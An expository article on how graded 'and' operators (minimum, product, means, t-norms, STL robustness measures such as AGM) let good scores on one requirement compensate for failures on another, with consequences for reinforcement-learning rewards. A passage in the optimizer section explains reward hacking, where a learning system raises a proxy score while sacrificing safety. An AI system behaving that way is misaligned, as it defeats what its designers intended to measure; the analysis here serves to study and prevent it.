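# Graded conjunction: when a high score on one requirement can make up for failing another

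## Graded requirements and the ways of combining them

A specification states what a system has to do, and most specifications join several requirements with "and". For example, a delivery robot has to reach its destination and hit nobody. In ordinary logic, "A and B" has the value 1 (true) if A and B are both 1, and 0 (false) otherwise.

Engineers, statisticians and people who train machine-learning systems often replace these yes-or-no answers with numbers. A robot that passes a pedestrian at two metres and one that passes at ten centimetres have both hit nobody, but most people would call the first safer. A program that searches for a good route also has to compare imperfect routes by how close they are to acceptable. A *satisfaction value* is a number, here between 0 and 1, that measures how well the system meets one requirement. A *graded conjunction* is a formula that combines the satisfaction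 values of requirements joined by "and" into one value.

Many formulas are consistent with Boolean "and", because it fixes the result only at the four points where both inputs are 0 or 1. Fuzzy logic, the branch of logic that works with degrees of truth, grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, it is standard to assume that the connectives behave classically at 0 and 1. *Radial Fuzzy Systems* (2015) calls a whole family of functions "fuzzy conjunctions" because they agree with "and" at those four points. The lower of the two values, their product, and max(x + y − 1, 0) all agree with "and" there, but at (0.5, 0.5) they give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

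### Seven rules and two comparisons

A vehicle might be graded on two requirements, safety (s) and speed (v). The minimum, min(s, v), is the lower of the two values. The product is s × v. The geometric mean is the square root of s × v (for n requirements, the nth root of the product). It ranks outcomes in the same order as the product but keeps the original scale, so two values of 0.5 give 0.5.

The weighted average is w × s + (1 − w) × v, with a weight w between 0 and 1; w = 0.5 gives the equal average. The plain sum, s + v, ranks outcomes in the same order as the equal average as long as the number of requirements is fixed. But the sum can exceed 1, and each further requirement adds to it. If the score accumulates over time, each further second of driving also adds to it.

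Gate times average is g × (s + v)/2, where g is 1 if safety reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. The factor g is a *gate*, a pass/fail condition that makes the whole score zero when it is not met.

Lexicographic order compares options on safety first and on speed only if safety is tied, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. It ranks options without giving them scores. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, similarly classes leximin, a related procedure, as a way of ranking and not as an aggregation function. No real-valued formula can reproduce the lexicographic order over all pairs of safety and speed levels. Each safety level would need its own interval of scores, with no overlap between levels. Every such interval contains a rational number, and there are more safety levels than rational numbers.

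Some of these rules do not extend Boolean "and", which gives 0 whenever either input is 0. The equal average of (0, 1) is 0.5. Gate times average, with a gate on safety alone, gives 0 for (0, 1) but 0.5 for (1, 0). Designers still use these rules where the written specification has the word "and".

The table applies the rules to two comparisons, with each outcome written as (safety, speed). The average has equal weights, and the gate requires a safety score of at least 0.4.

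| Rule | (0.3, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.5) | Ranked higher | (0, 1.0) | (0.4, 0.4) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.40 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.3, 1.0) | 0 | 0.16 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.3, 1.0) | 0 | 0.40 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Equal average | 0.65 | 0.50 | (0.3, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0, 1.0) |
| Plain sum | 1.30 | 1.00 | (0.3, 1.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | (0, 1.0) |
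| Gate times average | 0 | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.40 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Lexicographic, safety first | no score | no score | (0.5, 0.5) | no score | no score | (0.4, 0.4) |

The product gives the same result as the average in the first comparison, where safety is poor, and the same result as the minimum in the second, where safety is zero. A designer who tests a product rule only on cases of total failure will see it match the minimum every time, and may wrongly expect the same for partial failures. The gate's result depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the outcome (0.3, 1.0) would score 0.65 and win the first comparison.

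### The trade-off rate

*Compensation* means that a better value on one requirement makes up for a worse value on another. In *PEJWAK*, a paper on combining criteria in decision analysis, Edalatpanah (2026) argues that compensation is not all-or-nothing, since a rule can limit how much one value offsets another and at what stage. If the rule is a smooth formula, compensation can be measured with calculus.

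Let f(s, v) be the combined value. A small change ds in safety and dv in speed changes f by (∂f/∂s) ds + (∂f/∂v) dv. The combined value stays constant when this expression is zero, and rearranging gives

−ds/dv = (∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂s).

This ratio of partial derivatives is the *trade-off rate*: the loss of safety, per unit of extra speed, that leaves the score unchanged.

For the weighted average, the rate at which speed makes up for lost safety is (1 − w)/w everywhere. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in speed makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, whether safety is 0.9 or 0.1. For the product, ∂f/∂v is s and ∂f/∂s is v, so the rate is s/v. It equals 1 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.3 at (0.3, 1.0) and 0.02 at (0.01, 0.5). As safety falls, making up for each further loss takes more speed, but the rate reaches zero only when safety is exactly zero. At every positive level, doubling the speed makes up for halving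 the safety, so (0.02, 0.5) and (0.01, 1.0) have the same product. In practice, the ceiling on speed limits how far safety can fall. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), safety can fall only to 0.25 without lowering the product, because speed cannot rise above 1. If speed had no upper bound, safety could fall to any positive value.

With the minimum, when safety is the lower value, extra speed doesn't change the score and the rate is zero. When safety is the higher value, it can drop to the level of speed without changing the score, so (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) score the same. Improving any requirement other than the worst leaves the score unchanged, an effect that engineers who work with temporal logic call shadowing.

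The power mean of two values, ((s^p + v^p)/2)^(1/p), is a family of formulas that connects the average to the minimum. As Marichal sets out, p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean and the minimum are the limits as p approaches 0 and minus infinity. The trade-off rate is (s/v)^(1 − p). When s = 0.3 and v = 1.0, the rate is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0.3 for the geometric mean and 0.09 for the harmonic mean.

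Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls p the "compensability exponent" and shows how much it affects the result. Combining the language model GPT-5's published scores for ten cognitive abilities gave an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is also zero. The 16% arises because Fourati's formula replaces any zero with one millionth for numerical stability. With ten scores, a floor a thousand times higher would multiply the geometric mean by the tenth root of 1,000, which is about 2, and raise it to roughly 32%. A product completely blocks compensation only when a score is zero, and the floor makes compensation possible even then.

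Edalatpanah considers it a defect that a single zero can cancel good results on all the other requirements, and proposes blending each value with the average of the values in the same outcome before adding the results. With two equally weighted requirements, (0, 1.0) then scores about 0.35 instead of 0, against 0.40 for (0.4, 0.4). The product also ranks (0.4, 0.4) higher, but under this method the outcome that fails one requirement completely scores almost as much. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the zero stands for, which could be a missing feature in a supplier's offer or a pedestrian's death.

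Trade-off rates also depend on how the designer turned measurements into satisfaction values. The equal average of (0, 1.0) is 0.5 and that of (0.6, 0.6) is 0.6, so the second outcome ranks higher. Squaring every value preserves the order of values on each requirement, but the averages become 0.5 and 0.36, which reverses the ranking. Ranking by the minimum is unaffected by any such relabelling, provided that the same one applies to both requirements. This is why Marichal restricts ordinal scales, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning, to operations that compare values. To use an average, someone must also decide how much a step on the safety scale counts relative to an equal step on the speed scale.

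### Passing despite a failure, and ranking one failure above another

Objections to compensation often come with an example like the one in da Rocha and Costa (2025), in *A Totally Non-Compensatory Multi-Criteria Method for Evaluating and Improving Level of Satisfaction*: the attractive look of a meal should not make up for its very poor taste. That objection can mean two things. It may mean that a meal with very poor taste should never count as a good meal. It may also mean that, of two bad meals, the worse-tasting one should never come out ahead because it looks nicer. Decision theorists have stricter formal definitions of a non-compensatory rule, but these two questions already separate most of the formulas in use:

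- Can a failure on one requirement become a pass overall?
- Can a worse failure rank above a milder one?

Suppose that 0.6 is the pass mark for each requirement and for the combined value. Under the equal average, (0.3, 1.0) scores 0.65 and passes even though safety fails badly. Under the geometric mean, (0.4, 1.0) scores 0.63 and also passes. The product cannot pass a case that fails either requirement, because multiplying by a number no greater than 1 never raises a value. Marichal calls a function *conjunctive* if its result never exceeds the lowest input, and *internal* if the result lies between the lowest and the highest. A good score can offset a bad one under internal functions, which include all the means. Under a conjunctive function with one shared pass mark, a case that fails any requirement also fails overall.

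With the product, the answer to the second question is still yes. Both (0.3, 1.0) and (0.5, 0.5) fail on safety, and the one with the worse safety score ranks higher. Anyone who checks only that failures do not pass will miss this.

With a combined pass mark of 0.6, the product rejects every outcome that fails a requirement, but it also rejects some that meet them all. The outcome (0.7, 0.7) meets both requirements, yet its product is 0.49. Ten requirements satisfied at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35. A designer might lower the combined pass mark to 0.36, the product when two requirements are each just met at 0.6. But then (0.4, 1.0), with a product of 0.40, passes despite failing on safety. The protection against such failures therefore depends on the pass mark as much as on the formula. Only the minimum reaches a shared pass mark exactly when every requirement does, wherever that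 mark is set. In signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on measured signals, the mark is zero, and a way of combining scores is called sound when the sign of the combined value always agrees with whether the whole specification holds.

Under the minimum, the answer to both questions is "no", if a "worse" failure means a lower value on the weakest requirement. A gate set at the safety pass mark also stops any safety failure from passing, but it scores all such failures zero, so a near miss and a disaster look the same. Lexicographic order ranks by safety first and uses speed only to break ties, so (0.51, 0) ranks above (0.50, 1.0).

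### T-norms, and why the minimum stands alone

Logicians instead asked which properties any graded "and" ought to have. They borrowed a type of function from the study of probabilistic metric spaces, in which the distance between two points is a probability distribution rather than a single number. The function is called a *triangular norm*, or t-norm, because it generalizes the triangle inequality in those spaces. A t-norm T takes two values between 0 and 1 and returns a third. *(S,N,T)-Implications* (2021) states the four conditions it must meet. The order of the inputs does not matter, so T(x, y) = T(y, x). Their grouping does not matter either, so T(x, T(y, z)) = T(T(x, y), z). Raising an input never lowers the result. A fully satisfied requirement has no effect, so T(x, 1) = x.

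By the last two conditions, T(x, y) is at most T(x, 1) = x, since y is at most 1. By symmetry, it is also at most y. Every t-norm is therefore at most the minimum, and gives 0 when either input is 0. The minimum and the product are t-norms, and so is the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(x + y − 1, 0). The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives much lower scores than the other two when both inputs are in the middle of the range. It gives 0 to both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4), while (0.3, 1.0) still gets 0.3.

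The average is not a t-norm. It breaks the last condition, because a perfect value on one requirement raises the result. It also breaks the grouping condition. Averaging 0 with 1, then averaging the result with 1, gives 0.75, but averaging the two 1s first and then averaging the result with 0 gives 0.5. When averages are nested, moving the brackets therefore changes the weight of each requirement.

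A function is *idempotent* if combining a value with itself gives that value back: T(x, x) = x. Among t-norms only the minimum has this property, and the proof is short. Take x no greater than y. Then

x = T(x, x) ≤ T(x, y) ≤ T(x, 1) = x.

The first step follows from idempotence, the two inequalities hold because raising an input never lowers the result, and the last step uses the condition on 1. Both ends of the chain equal x, so T(x, y) = x, which is the minimum. *Lagrangian Fuzzy Dynamics of Physical and Non-Physical Systems* (2014) gives the corresponding argument for "or", showing that the maximum is the only idempotent choice.

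Idempotence matters when a specification contains the same requirement twice, perhaps in different words. With the minimum, the duplicate changes nothing. With the product, a requirement satisfied at 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With an average, the duplicate doubles the requirement's weight. Logicians have a reason for wanting an "and" that isn't idempotent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the intuition that using a partly true hypothesis twice in an argument may leave the conclusion less certain than using it once.

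No formula has displaced all the others because, as Marichal reports, no function is at once continuous, idempotent (equal scores combine to that same score), unaffected by how the requirements are grouped, and strictly increasing (any improvement on any requirement raises the score). The minimum has the first three properties but not the fourth, so improving any requirement except the lowest-scoring one leaves the score unchanged. The product is not idempotent, and the average depends on the grouping.

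### What an optimizer does with a possible exchange

A person comparing three or four cars may never meet a case where the choice of formula matters. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the option with the highest score, goes through a much larger range of cases, and it gives up safety for speed whenever that raises the score.

Suppose that safety falls linearly with speed, s = 1 − 0.8v, so each unit of speed reduces safety by 0.8 units. The equal average has a trade-off rate of 1 everywhere, so every increase in speed raises the score, and the search ends at maximum speed, where (s, v) = (0.2, 1.0). The product's trade-off rate, s/v, falls as speed rises, and the search stops at (0.5, 0.625), where the rate equals 0.8. The minimum is highest where safety and speed are equal, at about (0.56, 0.56). Gate times average, with the safety gate at 0.4, leads to (0.4, 0.75), exactly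 on the threshold. Lexicographic order with safety first leads to (1, 0), where the vehicle does not move.

If the designer wants the average, (0.2, 1.0) is the right answer. If the average only stands in for what the designer wants, optimizing it can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a learning system raises its reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They distinguish a true reward from a proxy, the imperfect substitute that the system optimizes, and call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. In the example above, suppose the designer cares about the worse of the two values but scores the average. Moving from (0.56, 0.56) to (0.2, 1.0) raises the proxy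 from 0.56 to 0.60 and cuts the true value from 0.56 to 0.2.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. Suppose the base driver scores (0.6, 0.5), with a true value of 0.5, the lower of the two scores. Optimizing the average is then reward hacking, because the true value ends at 0.2, but optimizing the product is not, because the true value ends at 0.5. By the stricter standard of Skalse and colleagues, the product is hackable too, because moving from (0.556, 0.556) to (0.5, 0.625) raises the product slightly and lowers the true value.

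That stricter standard is very hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (ways of behaving that may include random choices), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the system visits each situation and takes each action. When two linear functions rise in different directions, some change always raises one and lowers the other. The theorem covers rewards that add up step by step, so it does not directly apply to a minimum of two totals. Skalse and colleagues also showed that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist over finite sets of policies.

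## Signal temporal logic: the minimum and its replacements

Engineers who specify how robots and vehicles should behave have traditionally used the minimum as their rule for "and". Their requirements concern measurements that change over time, such as position, speed or battery level. Many write these requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 to monitor real-valued signals. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé and Maler defined a number that measures how well a signal meets an STL formula. Later authors have kept the language but disagreed about how to define the number, largely because learning algorithms now use it as a reward.

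### One formula and its robustness value

An STL formula starts from inequalities about a signal at one instant. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with temporal operators that cover a window of time. The operator G means "always during the window" and F means "eventually, at some moment in the window". A formula for the delivery robot might read

G[0,60] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,60] (g ≤ 0.2)

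where d is the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian and g is the distance to the destination. For the next 60 seconds the robot must always stay at least half a metre from every pedestrian, and at some moment it must come within 20 centimetres of its destination.

The *robustness value* is STL's satisfaction value. It can be any real number, positive or negative, and the pass mark is zero. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards:

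- An inequality gets its margin, here d − 0.5 and 0.2 − g.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian is 0.8 metres and it ends up 0.1 metres from its destination. "Always" gives 0.3, "eventually" gives 0.1, and the whole formula scores 0.1.

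### What the minimum secures, and its two costs

The minimum makes the robustness value sound, so its sign shows whether the whole formula holds. Authors differ on whether a value of exactly zero counts as a pass or as inconclusive. The size of the value shows how much error the result can tolerate. In the example, no error smaller than 0.1 metres in the measured distances could turn the pass into a failure.

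A high score on one requirement cannot make up for failing another either. If the robot passes a pedestrian at 0.4 metres, the formula's score is at most −0.1, however precisely the robot parks. Passing at 0.3 metres lowers that maximum further.

The minimum's first drawback is shadowing, which matters most when an algorithm has to learn from the score. Suppose that a robot must visit two depots and its current route misses each by three metres. A new route that passes one metre closer to the first depot and no closer to the second gets the same score. Many learning algorithms try random variations of their current behaviour and keep those that score higher, so they would not keep the new route. Shadowing also happens over time, because "always" and "eventually" each take their score from a single instant.

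Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, give an example where the minimum assigns the same score to five requirements all met at 1 as to one requirement met at 1 and several others met at 10.

The second drawback is that the margins must be comparable. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5, and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 with a battery level of 80, the margins are 1 and 50. The combined value is their minimum, 1, and it would be the same at any battery level from 31 to 100.

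The choice of unit can matter just as much. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart. The specification required the cart always to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The position margin cannot exceed 0.1, so neither can the score, as Kapoor and colleagues note. When the cart is centred, tilt affects the score only beyond 11.9 degrees if the formula measures the angle in degrees, but beyond about 6.3 degrees if it uses radians. Changing the unit does not change the sign of the score, so the score remains sound, but it can change which of two passing runs ranks higher.

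Mehdipour and colleagues deal with scale by mapping every signal to the interval from −1 to 1, computing the margins, and then halving them. In the battery example, the two values become 0.1 and 0.5. Rescaling makes them comparable, but someone still has to choose which range of each signal maps to that interval. It also doesn't remove shadowing, because with the minimum, the battery level would still not affect the score anywhere above 40.

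### The arithmetic-geometric mean

Mehdipour and colleagues therefore replaced the minimum itself. Their *arithmetic-geometric mean robustness* (AGM) uses one formula when every requirement holds and another when at least one fails. With values η₁ to ηₘ between −1 and 1, the combined value is

- [(1 + η₁) × … × (1 + ηₘ)]^(1/m) − 1, if every value is above zero;
- [min(η₁, 0) + … + min(ηₘ, 0)] / m, otherwise.

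The first line adds 1 to each value, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts 1. The second line averages the values after replacing each success with zero.

This rule is sound. If all the values are positive, every factor in the product exceeds 1, so the result is above zero. If any requirement fails, the average contains a negative term and no positive ones, so the result is below zero. The second line must use the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas print a maximum there, which would give (−0.2, 1.0) a score of 0.5 and turn a failure into a pass. They treat the rule as sound in their tables and discussion, so the error appears to affect only the printed formula.

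AGM can rank an outcome with a worse failure above one with milder failures. Dividing the outcomes (−2, 10) and (−1.5, −1.5) by 10 to bring them into range gives (−0.2, 1.0) and (−0.15, −0.15). AGM scores the first −0.1 and the second −0.15, so it ranks the first higher even though its worst failure is deeper. The minimum scores them −0.2 and −0.15 and ranks the second higher.

The passing score of 1.0 does not affect this result, since (−0.2, 0) also scores −0.1. AGM rewards having one failure instead of two. As long as both requirements fail, the trade-off rate is 1, so reducing one violation by 0.05 makes up for increasing the other by 0.05. Once a requirement passes, further gains on it cannot make up for the other's failure.

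Averaging also applies across time, because "always" is an "and" over all the instants in the window. In a window of 100 steps, a single violation of −0.5 scores −0.005, the same as a violation of −0.005 at every step. The score stays negative, but averaging makes a short, severe violation in a long run look trivial.

When every requirement passes, AGM lets a larger margin on one make up for a smaller margin on another. The outcome (0.1, 1.0) scores 0.48 and (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.2, so the outcome with the smaller safety margin ranks higher. Suppose a planner can choose any speed margin y up to 1, and the safety margin is 0.6 − 0.5y. The minimum is highest at (0.4, 0.4). AGM is highest at (0.1, 1.0), where the robot is at top speed and has a quarter of the safety margin it has at (0.4, 0.4).

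Mehdipour and colleagues nevertheless present AGM as the better protection against disturbances. They tested this claim on a simulated robot that had to visit one region between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. They computed control inputs with AGM as the objective and again with a smooth approximation of the minimum, added random noise to the inputs, and simulated the results 100 times at various noise levels. The AGM plan failed 41% of the time, and the plan from the smooth approximation failed 58% of the time.

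The improvement comes from the way AGM treats "eventually". Its rule mirrors the one for "and" and averages the positive values over the window, so a robot scores higher by arriving early and staying longer. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal that exceeds its threshold by 0.5 throughout the window scores 0.5, and one that does so at a single moment scores 0.125. The minimum-based value is 0.5 for both. A robot that stays in the region for several steps is more likely to be there at least once when noise pushes it around.

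The task had no "always" requirement, so it could not show a safety margin being traded away. The comparison was also with an approximation, not the minimum itself. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends AGM to continuous time and proves that the extension is also sound.

The smooth approximation can score a failed requirement as satisfied. It replaces the maximum of several values with (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value), and the minimum with a similar expression, so that methods that need derivatives can be used. The result overstates the maximum by up to ln(m)/β for m values. With β = 10, the setting that Mehdipour and colleagues used in one of their comparisons, a robot that stays 0.1 outside its target for five steps gets an "eventually" value of about +0.06, which wrongly indicates that it reached the target.

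### Six properties that conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas looked at the problem from the side of the learning algorithm. They observed that a designer only needs to choose the formula for "and" and let "not" reverse the sign. "Or" then follows from "and" by De Morgan's law ("A or B" is the same as "not both not-A and not-B"), "always" is an "and" over time, and "eventually" is an "or" over time. They listed six properties that the "and" operator should have:

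1. *Soundness*: the combined value is at least zero exactly when the specification holds.
2. *Idempotence and commutativity*: equal values combine to that same value, and order does not matter.
3. *Weak smoothness*: the operator is continuous everywhere, and its gradient is continuous wherever a single requirement has the lowest value.
4. *Shadow-lifting*: when all values are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the combined value at a positive rate.
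5. *Boundedness*: the combined value lies between the lowest and the highest value.
6. *Scale invariance*: multiplying every value by the same non-negative number multiplies the combined value by that number.

Weak smoothness is a compromise, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operator A can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose two requirements have values x and y, and y stays fixed at some positive number while x rises through zero. The specification fails while x is negative and holds from zero onwards, so soundness makes A(x, y) change sign at x = 0. If A is smooth, it is also continuous, so A(0, y) = 0 for every positive y. By the same argument, A(x, 0) = 0 for every positive x.

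The operator is therefore zero along both positive axes near the origin, so its two partial derivatives at the origin are zero. If it is smooth, A(ε, ε) must then be much smaller than ε when ε is small, which contradicts the idempotence requirement that A(ε, ε) = ε. The region where both requirements hold has a corner at the origin, and a smooth function that is zero along both edges of the corner cannot also increase between them as fast as idempotence requires.

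An idempotent operator A with the shadow-lifting property cannot be associative, meaning that the way the requirements are grouped must affect its score. If A were associative, it would give the values (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) the same score. The two 1s in the first case could be combined into a single 1, and the two values of 1 + ε in the second case into a single 1 + ε, leaving A(1, 1 + ε) in both cases. Under shadow-lifting the second score should be higher, because two requirements have improved instead of one. If A is smooth at the point where all values are equal, each of the three requirements contributes a third of its improvement there, so the scores are about 1 + ε/3 and 1 + 2ε/3. Every t-norm is associative, so A cannot be a t-norm.

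The most awkward result is that an operator with all six properties cannot be monotone, so improving a requirement sometimes lowers the combined value. The argument uses two facts about an outcome in which one requirement fails with a value of −1 and the other has a value y.

For the first fact, both values equal −1 when y = −1, so the combined value is also −1 by idempotence. A small increase in y then raises the combined value above −1 by shadow-lifting.

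Second, the combined value returns to −1 as y grows without limit. Soundness and continuity make A(x, 1) zero at x = 0, and boundedness keeps it at or above x on both sides of zero. Weak smoothness guarantees that the curve has a slope at x = 0, and that slope must be 1 because the curve touches the line A = x there and never goes below it. So A(x, 1) is approximately x when x is close to zero. By scale invariance, A(−1, y) = y × A(−1/y, 1), and for large y this is approximately y × (−1/y) = −1.

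The combined value therefore rises above −1 and then comes back down, although y has been improving all the way.

Varnai and Dimarogonas accepted this tradeoff and built an operator with all six properties. It is a weighted average whose weights fall exponentially as values rise above the lowest one. When a requirement fails, the formula converts every value into a negative number, so that large successes cannot pull the average above zero. With lowest value m < 0 and r = (value − m)/m, the combined value is Σ m exp((1 + ν) r) / Σ exp(ν r). The parameter ν sets how quickly the weights fall, and as it grows the operator approaches the minimum.

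The non-monotone behaviour appears at ν = 3, the value in their experiments. There, (−1, −1) scores −1 and (−1, −0.63) scores −0.923, but repairing the second failure completely, to (−1, 0), lowers the score to −0.970, and (−1, 1) scores −0.998. Both the drop and the compensation are small, since with two requirements the second can lift the score by less than 8% of the worst value's magnitude. A worse failure can still outrank a milder one, since (−1, −0.63) ranks above (−0.95, −0.95), but (−2, 10) no longer ranks above (−1.5, −1.5).

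| Property | Minimum | AGM | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | yes | yes |
| Idempotent and commutative | yes | yes | yes |
| Weakly smooth | yes (see below) | no | yes |
| Shadow-lifting | no | yes | yes |
| Bounded by lowest and highest value | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale-invariant | yes | no | yes |
| Monotone | yes | yes | no |
| Associative | yes | no | no |

Varnai and Dimarogonas's table lists the minimum as failing weak smoothness. But their definition exempts points where two requirements tie for the lowest value, and the minimum has kinks only at those points. Under that definition, the minimum is monotone and has all six properties except shadow-lifting. A measure with the other five properties can therefore gain shadow-lifting only by giving up monotonicity.

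That result does not apply to AGM because AGM lacks two of the six properties. Its lack of continuity is the more serious problem. For the outcome (x, 1.0), the score approaches 0.41 as x falls towards zero, then drops to 0 when x is zero.

### An experiment with three operators

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the three operators on one small task. A simulated robot with a top speed of 1 started midway between two circular regions. Over a ten-second run, it had to visit both regions in every four-second window, with a robustness value of at least 0.05 and as little control effort as possible. The learning algorithm could not easily distinguish between two candidate solutions. One was feasible, but the other required the robot to travel 1.11 units in one second, which exceeded its top speed, so an algorithm that settled on that solution got stuck.

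The learning algorithm repeatedly tried random variations of its current plan and moved towards the better ones, with a penalty for negative robustness values. Varnai and Dimarogonas ran it 25 times for each combination of operator and guidance. Guidance was a built-in controller that nudged the robot towards the feasible solution. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a feasible solution.

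| Operator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the algorithm had no guidance, the minimum found the feasible solution most often, despite its shadowing. It succeeded in 21 of 25 runs, against 15 for the new operator, though the difference could be partly chance. In successful runs, the new operator met the specification 20–25% sooner than the minimum.

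AGM's poor result is harder to dismiss. With weak guidance it succeeded in only 7 of 25 runs, fewer than with no guidance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the learning method probably works poorly with a score that jumps, and that AGM may reward an increase on a single requirement too much, which draws the algorithm towards the infeasible solution. They also object that AGM favours arriving early and staying long, which a specification that says only "eventually" does not require.

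This task with two nearby regions shows that removing shadowing does not guarantee better learning, though one task is not enough to determine which operator is best in general. The flat spots in the minimum slow the search, but a formula that rewards partial progress can lead the search to a point from which it cannot satisfy the specification.

### Giving up soundness

Since no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere, a designer has to drop one of the three. Varnai and Dimarogonas dropped full smoothness. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, dropped soundness instead. Their operator adds up the n values, subtracts a penalty that depends on the gap δ between the highest and the lowest, and divides by n:

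(Σ values − δ × erf(μδ)) / n

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input grows from zero, and μ is a setting they fixed at 0.3. For two requirements, the formula gives the plain average when erf is 0 and the minimum when it is 1.

With their setting, the outcome (−0.2, 1.0) scores about +0.17, so it passes because success on one requirement makes up for failing the other. More requirements make this easier. The operator becomes the minimum when its settings go to infinity, as Singh and Saha state, but only for two requirements. In that limit, the values (−1, 5, 5) give (9 − 6)/3 = 1, a clear pass, while the minimum is −1.

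Singh and Saha defend the choice by arguing that a reward does not need a meaningful zero. A specification may be too demanding for any controller to meet in full. Training on it can still lead to good behaviour even if the score never becomes positive, and a relaxed version of the specification might lead to the same behaviour with positive scores. They are right about the zero point, but a learning algorithm also depends on how the reward ranks imperfect behaviours, and in that ranking the operator lets a large gain on one requirement make up for a violation of another.

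They compared five operators on six standard simulated robots. Five of the specifications paired a progress requirement with a safety requirement. The one-legged hopper, for example, had to reach a speed of 0.5 within 15 time steps and always keep its body above a height of 0.7 and its tilt below 1. The controllers trained with the new operator travelled furthest on every robot. The two-legged walker covered 18.7 units, compared with 8.6 for the minimum, and the humanoid covered 26.8, compared with 6.7.

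Controllers trained with the new operator met the safety requirement in 100 of 100 test runs on four robots and in 99 on the fifth, even though the formula would allow safety to suffer. Those trained with the minimum met it in 99 or 100. The average safety margin did shrink on some robots, from 0.71 to 0.59 for the walker and from 0.32 to 0.30 for the four-legged "ant". Singh and Saha accept smaller margins in exchange for faster movement. AGM did badly on safety too, as the hopper and walker controllers trained with it failed the requirement in every test run.

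These robots are a mild test of compensation because a robot that falls over also stops making progress, so the two requirements mostly favour the same behaviour. A car that can save time by driving closer to pedestrians would be a harder test. The 100 test runs measure how much a trained controller varies from run to run, but not how much the result depends on chance in training.

Singh and Saha's summary table lists AGM as lacking boundedness, but Varnai and Dimarogonas say it has this property. Varnai and Dimarogonas are right, because both branches of the formula give results between the lowest and highest values.

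### What recent work uses as the reward

Researchers still use plain minimum-based robustness as a reward. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) used the robustness of STL formulas to reward an agent in Minigrid, a set of simple grid games, so that they could study the geometry of what its neural network had learned.

Longer tasks raise a problem mostly unrelated to compensation, because a robustness value describes a whole run, while a learning algorithm needs a reward at each step, before the run ends. For unfinished runs, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that is certain to contain the final robustness value. It also uses robustness to give the agent finer guidance as it explores.

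Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the minimum as the measure of success and add terms to help the learning algorithm. Their specifications are trees whose leaves are STL formulas and whose branches include a node that requires at least M of its parts to succeed. When M equals the number of parts, the node is an ordinary "and" and gets the value of its weakest part. At each step, the agent's main reward is the change in the robustness of the run so far, so these rewards add up to the final robustness value, apart from discounting and a constant.

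To counter shadowing, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add a second reward based on the sum of the robustness values of all the parts. Progress on any part then brings an immediate reward, even when another part is holding the score down. Rewarding the sum itself would let one part offset another, so they reward the change in the sum at each step and set the sum to zero at the end of the run. Over the whole run, these changes add up to a constant that depends on the starting state, so the added reward doesn't change the ranking of complete runs.

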